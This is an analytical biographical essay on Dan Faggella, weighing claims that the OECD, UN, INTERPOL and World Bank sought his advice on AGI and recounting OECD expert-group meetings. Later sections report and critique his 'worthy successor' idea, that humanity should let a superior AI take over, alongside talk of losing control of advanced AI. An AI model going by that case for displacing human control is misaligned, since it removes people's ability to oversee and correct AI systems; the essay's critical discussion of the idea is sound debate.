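Faggella has advised the OECD on AGI in the sense that he belongs to a group there whose remit includes it. There is no good evidence that he has advised the United Nations, INTERPOL or the World Bank on it. The Lifeboat Foundation nonetheless writes that all four bodies regularly call on him to address AI's "near-term and existential risks". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In discussions of AI, the phrase usually refers to AGI, or something more powerful, escaping human control.

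Other biographies make smaller claims. The OECD introduces him as a speaker on the "use-cases and ROI" (return on investment) of AI in business and doesn't mention AGI. Emerj's biography also covers only business and near-term effects. The OECD's profile still calls him chief executive, but the Lifeboat Foundation's biography calls him founder and strategic adviser, so the Lifeboat text dates from 2025 or later. By then he had started *The Trajectory* and AGI had become his main public subject. Its wording probably describes old engagements in terms of his current interests.

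### The UN, INTERPOL and the World Bank

The claim that Faggella advised these bodies on AGI is weakest for the World Bank, which paid for research on tools that health systems could use soon. It is slightly stronger for INTERPOL. His 2018 slides covered developments some way into the future, and his 2019 talk was about who would control virtual worlds, but both dealt with surveillance, fakes and political power. At the UN he explained the basics to diplomats in Geneva, showed a deepfake in New York and spoke about disinformation during the pandemic. Even the remarks that someone had him remove in 2019 were about propaganda and state control. The accounts of these events are short, so one can only guess whether he brought up AGI in an answer or an informal conversation.

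Faggella had views on AGI by then. In *The International Governance of AI*, he writes that the long-term power struggle over AI has been his theme since before his first TEDx talk in 2014 and compelled him to found Emerj. The Lifeboat Foundation lists TEDx talks called "What will we do when the robots can feel?" and "Tinkering with consciousness". AGI is missing from the institutional talks, most likely because his hosts had asked for something else.

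### The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures

The OECD set up this group to help governments prepare for future AI. According to the OECD's concept note, the group's remit includes the possible long-term arrival of AGI. The OECD accepts that experts disagree about whether and when AGI will arrive, but reports broad agreement that governments should plan for it well in advance.

The three co-chairs are the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the German government official Michael Schönstein. They announced the group on the OECD's website the day before its first meeting, on 13 July 2023. They had spent several months choosing members with different backgrounds and "positions on current debates in the AI community". They don't explain why they chose Faggella. His listing under "Business" suggests they wanted him for his knowledge of industry, though his views on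 AGI would also have added to the variety.

According to the OECD's summary of the first meeting, members disagreed about whether AGI is possible, whether it might threaten humanity's survival, and how much time such questions deserve compared with the problems of existing AI. One member suggested that narrowing the disagreement over existential risk would make effective policy easier. Others thought governments tended to regulate too early, on the basis of hypothetical harms.

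The summary doesn't attribute these opinions to anyone, so any of them could be Faggella's. His attendance is also slightly uncertain. The list of participants has 54 names, which is the size of the whole group, but the document mentions members who couldn't come and sent written comments, so the OECD may have printed the membership list.

Each member also has little time to contribute. The plan in the concept note was for 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks. If all 54 people had spoken equally, each would have had less than two minutes per meeting. The group met less often than planned, with its sixth meeting coming 16 months after its first.

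### When did he join?

The two starting dates in his biographies, 2018 and 2019, are too early to fit the OECD's records. They probably refer to ONE AI, a network that the OECD says was formed in 2020. The OECD had a panel in 2018 and 2019, the Expert Group on AI (AIGO), which worked on the AI Principles, but its list of participants, which covers outside contributors and subgroup helpers as well as members, doesn't include Faggella. The most likely starting dates are therefore about 2020 for ONE AI and July 2023 for the Futures group. He may have had informal contact with the OECD before then, but its published lists don't show any.

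### The meeting of November 2024

The expert group met in Paris on 14 November, according to OECD (2024). Emerj's report gives the dates as 12–13 November, which were the dates of the Global Partnership on AI's plenary. The OECD names only the speakers, so the evidence that Faggella attended the group's meeting comes from Emerj's report, which includes a photograph of him at a roundtable during the plenary.

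Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, presented a draft of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which governments had commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Two governance researchers, Robert Trager and Jonas Schuett, then joined OECD staff to present a survey of 166 experts on the thresholds beyond which an AI system would face extra rules. Participants compared these thresholds to speed limits, which make sense because danger rises sharply above a certain speed. They doubted that every risk from AI rises in the same way.

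The last item was what to do in 2025, with proposals covering AI agents (systems that act with some independence), "red lines" that AI in high-risk industries should not cross, and safety built in from the design stage. Members thought the group was most useful for writing scenarios. They favoured one set on what AI might be able to do and when, and another on how this would affect areas such as healthcare, education and energy.

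Emerj's report on the meeting describes a "rare candid discussion on AGI", in which some participants worried about losing control of advanced AI but most hesitated to make this a near-term priority. The OECD's summary never uses the term AGI. The closest it comes is a remark that experts disagree about some risks because they differ on how fast they expect AI to improve.

Both accounts could be accurate. Official summaries tend to leave out sharper exchanges, and Emerj may have included conversations from the plenary. "Rare" is harder to accept, because members had argued about AGI at their first meeting. If Emerj is right about the majority, AGI concerned only a minority even in the one group whose remit included it. Emerj doesn't say which side Faggella took.

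### What the group produced

On the day of the meeting, the OECD published its main report from the group's first year, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). It identifies ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities for governments. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better forecasting. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that harm democracy, concentration of power, accidents in critical systems and worse inequality. The policy priorities include clearer rules on who is liable for harm, red lines, investment in AI safety and proper procedures for managing risk.

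Some of this resembles Faggella's warnings since 2019 about disinformation and concentrated power, but it didn't necessarily come from him. The co-chairs had listed "extreme concentrations of power" and "disinformation campaigns at scale" as risks in their announcement, before the group had met.

One anonymous comment from the 2024 meeting sounds more like Faggella. An expert wanted the group to explore unusual social changes, such as whether bots might come to mediate much of the contact between people, which is very close to Faggella's essays on digital life. But several other members might have said the same kind of thing, and a guess based on style isn't evidence that the comment was his.

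Schönstein told members that the group's scenarios had been a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance. Faggella therefore belongs to a panel whose work informed discussions between states. That is a respectable credential, but it does not show that the OECD sought his advice on existential risk.

### His case for international governance

Faggella's own views are easier to establish. He expects AGI and brain-computer interfaces to change both geopolitics and what it means to be human. Whoever controls such technology gains power, and he thinks powerful people will compete and come into conflict unless they deliberately build an alternative. He sums this up in the slogan "We unite or we fight". He presents the essay as a first attempt at dealing with the power struggles of the next forty years.

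The obvious objection is that rivalry makes an agreement both desirable and unlikely. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) names three obstacles for the UN's new scientific panel and intergovernmental dialogue on AI: too little money, the contest between the United States and China, and weak means of enforcement. One of Faggella's guests, the head of UNICRI's AI centre, adds a fourth in The Trajectory's *Irakli Beridze* (2025). He points out that the chemical weapons states gave up were narrow, outdated and ultimately unwanted, whereas everybody wants advanced AI.

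Faggella has a partial reply. His argument starts from rivalry, and elsewhere he concedes that international organisations won't win the contest and asks only that they referee it. This explains why an agreement would be worth having but not why Washington or Beijing would trust one. His emphasis on the hardware behind AI suggests a better answer. Inspectors can find large data centres, so a treaty could limit those. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less hardware, so any fixed limit would restrict them less over time.

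### The "worthy successor"

The other half of his position, the idea of a "worthy successor", is far more controversial. The term means an AI so far beyond people in ability and moral value that humanity would want it to take over. He was discussing the idea by May 2024, when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on it at the New York Academy of Sciences.

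Sigal Samuel attended and describes Faggella's argument in Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. He argues that consciousness, the capacity to have experiences and therefore to matter morally, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of joy and value that people can't imagine, he thinks people should be willing to let it.

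Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected at the symposium that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. He replied more seriously in his talk, arguing that it is parochial to tie all moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, takes a view related to Carson's in The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, where the successor is a wiser human civilisation with AI to help it think.

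That is a fair point against anyone who thinks only humans can matter, but Carson doesn't need to hold that view. Even if an AI could have experiences worth more than ours, humanity could create it and still survive, so Faggella needs a further argument for why humanity should give up control. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so people might also hand the world to a system that talks movingly about its feelings but has none. On Faggella's own terms, that would be the worst possible outcome because consciousness would be lost.

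He could answer that this is why he insists on "worthy". *The Trajectory* covers how people should define a successor as well as how they should create one, and international governance might give them time to find out. On that reading, the two halves of his position fit together quite well, but the whole plan depends on a test of worthiness that may never exist.

Samuel has a different complaint, which she discusses on the Vox podcast The Gray Area. She thinks the movement borrows old religious ideas about salvation and that AI is a dangerous thing to worship. The resemblance is real, but an argument can sound religious and still be right, so the problem of testing for consciousness seems more damaging.

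### AGI talks in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public record of Faggella speaking on AGI to a UN body or a government in either year, though he may have done so in private.

The record does contain interviews in which Faggella asks the questions. For the podcast The Trajectory, he interviewed the MIT physicist Max Tegmark about governing AGI at a side event of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit (The Trajectory's *Max Tegmark*). He also interviewed Stephen Ibaraki, who founded the AI for Good initiative at the UN's telecommunication agency (The Trajectory's *Stephen Ibaraki*). Beridze, who had invited Faggella to UN Headquarters in 2019 to show delegates a deepfake, discussed whether the UN could help govern AGI in an episode released on 10 October 2025.

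In this period, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, convened an expert panel that wrote a report on governing the transition to AGI. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) lists the panel's nine members, who include Bengio but not Faggella.
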